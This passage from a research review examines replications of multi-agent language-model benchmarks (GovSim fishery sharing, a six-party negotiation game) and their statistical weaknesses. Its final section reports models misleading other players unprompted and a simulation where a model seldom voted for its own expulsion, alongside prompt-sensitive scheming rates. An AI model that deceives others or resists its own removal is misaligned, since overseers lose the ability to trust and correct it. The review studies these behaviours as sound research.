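Two more teams repeated GovSim. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, reproduced the original results "to a large degree", including the advantage of larger models. Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tested newer models and found that some small ones also sustained the resource, notably a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The original claim that only the largest models succeed therefore reasonably described the models of early 2024 but does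 not apply to later ones. More runs with the old models would not have revealed this, because the difference comes from the change of models.

All three repetitions found that universalization prompts can help, but Silverio and colleagues question why. The original sentence tells agents that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount, so it gives them the answer to a calculation as well as a moral argument. Silverio and colleagues found that prompts with explicit numbers consistently beat abstract ethical ones, and attribute most of the benefit to the numbers. Van Erven and colleagues likewise found that older models gained a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better without them.

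Changing the scenario can also reverse a result. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fish with household rubbish that agents had to take out. GPT-4o-mini collapsed in every fishery run with the standard prompt but survived every rubbish run, as did several other models that had failed in the fishery. The researchers suggest this is due to loss aversion, meaning that agents try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A simpler possibility is that some agents tend to pick large numbers, which empties the lake but keeps the house clean.

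### A negotiation that one agent can solve alone

Two teams repeated a negotiation benchmark that Abdelnabi and colleagues published in 2024. In it, six parties negotiate the construction of a sports complex by settling five issues, which allow 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret score for every option and a minimum total it will accept. After 24 rounds of discussion, the lead negotiator proposes a final deal, which succeeds if at least five parties reach their minimum, including the two with a veto. In the original study, GPT-4 succeeded in 81% of games.

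In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) added a test without negotiation, in which a single agent playing the lead negotiator read the rules and proposed a deal. GPT-4o mini succeeded in eight of ten games when six agents negotiated, eight of ten when one agent reasoned over six steps, and nine of ten when one agent answered after a single step.

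Ten games per setup are too few to establish that the setups are equally good. The 95% interval for the difference between nine successes and eight is about 31 points either way, and narrowing it to 10 points would take about 96 games per setup. The results do show that a high score does not require communication, because the 95% interval for nine successes in ten starts at 55%, while a deal picked at random would be acceptable about 10% of the time.

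García and colleagues explain how the lead negotiator can reach a deal alone. A model can guess what each party will accept because the public description includes, for example, an environmental group's fears for the local dolphins and other cities' demands for compensation. The software also accepts a deal on the other parties' behalf whenever it meets their minimum, so they do not really vote. The original 81% is therefore evidence that GPT-4 can infer a compromise from a description, but weak evidence that it can negotiate. A similar check on GovSim gave better evidence that communication matters, since Piatti and colleagues found that agents overused the resource by 22% more when they could not talk.

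The other team supports this conclusion with a different method. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, wrote a simple program in which each party in turn adjusts the deal until it reaches its own minimum. The program uses no language model, but it can access the parties' secret scores. It succeeded in 63% of standard games, compared with 55% for GPT-4o mini, and in 68% of games in a harder version, compared with 15%. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues could not reproduce the 37% that the original study reported for a similar program in the standard game, because the code was unavailable and the description too vague.

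### Why two repetitions gave 80% and 55%

GPT-4o mini agents reached a deal in 80% of the ten games run by García and colleagues and in 55% of the 20 run by Carrasco Pollo and colleagues. Chance could explain the gap (*p* = 0.25), but the studies may also have differed in other ways. The original team had not published the prompts for some of its tests, so both later teams had to reconstruct them. The later teams also disagree on how many of the 720 deals in the standard game are acceptable, with 77 in one paper and 55 in the other.

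Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found two errors in the scoring code that could raise the success rate. One lowered the lead negotiator's minimum by 10 points. The other replaced an unreadable final deal with the last readable one.

Both teams traced many apparent leaks of secret information to the software. Agents tag their private reasoning and their public answer separately. If an agent left out a tag, the program sent its whole reply, including the private reasoning, to the other parties. Small models often made this mistake, so their formatting errors looked like an inability to keep secrets. The same bug in a Werewolf study would make a model seem very bad at deception.

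Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried 16 combinations of reasoning instructions to see how much the prompt mattered. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, which the paper describes as large variance. But with only 20 games per combination, chance would produce most of this variation. Apart from the 5% result, the rates differ no more than repeated samples from a single prompt would. Qwen2.5-72B's results, between 80% and 95%, also fit a single underlying rate.

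The team also repeated the original tests with selfish or hostile agents. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in an acceptable deal.

| Behaviour of the parties | GPT-4, original | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 81 | 55 | 85 |
| One party greedy | 57 | 80 | 95 |
| Lead negotiator greedy | 27 | 45 | 50 |
| Two parties greedy | 65 | 95 | 75 |
| All greedy | 26 | 50 | 15 |
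| One saboteur, free to choose a target | 63 | 90 | 85 |
| One saboteur, with a set target | 58 | 70 | 85 |

Some of the original findings appeared again. A greedy lead negotiator lowered the success rate for both new models. Making every agent greedy cut Qwen's success rate from 85% to 15%, a drop far larger than chance could explain. Greedy agents also scored higher, and a saboteur's target did worse.

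GPT-4 groups had done worse with a saboteur than without one, but GPT-4o mini groups did better, rising from 55% to 90%. This rise has a *p*-value of 0.03, which is not significant after correcting for the 12 comparisons in the table, so the saboteur may not have helped. The paper still counts the original claim about harm to the group as verified, which is too generous for GPT-4o mini. The change of model is the most obvious cause of the difference, but 20 games per condition are too few to be sure.

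### Deception and self-preservation

These repetitions all concern cooperation and bargaining, so they don't show whether published deception rates would replicate as well. WOLF, *The Traitors*, *LieCraft* and *Four Bridges* each use their own game, and none repeats another's configuration. New episodes would be especially useful for Payne's nuclear crises and Emergence World, whose main comparisons come from a few games or a single run.

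Some general findings have recurred across different games. Taylor and Bergen, Bhandary and colleagues, and Casey and colleagues all found that models sometimes mislead others when the prompt does not tell them to. In the two studies of *Among Us*, which used different software and models, deception was at most weakly linked to winning. These results support qualitative claims, but they cannot confirm a rate because the games and definitions differ.

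*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) reports the result closest to shutdown resistance in the GovSim family. Agents in a modified fishery simulation write laws as short programs and vote on them, and a law can expel a member. When there were too few fish for everyone, agents often proposed expulsions but rarely passed them. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when they would remove another agent and 3% when they would remove itself.

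Rehm also used new votes to check one of the findings. In the original games with scarce fish, expulsion laws passed 34% of the time when the preview showed nobody being removed yet and 6% when it named someone. The laws and situations differed, so the preview might not have caused the gap. Rehm then put one law to new votes, varying when the removal would happen. The law passed 55% of the time when the removal came later and 8% when the preview named the victim. The second test came from the same author, but it confirmed the pattern and ruled out the main alternative explanation.

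Another of Rehm's results is less secure. When fish were plentiful, letting agents make laws raised the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without starvation from 52.5% to 75.0%, with 40 runs in each condition. The *p*-value was 0.035, or 0.211 after correcting for six tests, yet Rehm states in the abstract, without qualification, that self-rule helps. If the true effect is as large as the observed one, an identical study would have only about a 60% chance of reaching significance, even before the correction.

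An attempt to repeat a scheming or shutdown study could fail because of small changes in wording, even with plenty of episodes. The scheming rates Elstner summarises depended heavily on the prompt. In Rehm's votes, changing one sentence of framing moved agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A team that repeated the vote from a published description, without the exact prompt, could get almost any rate in between.
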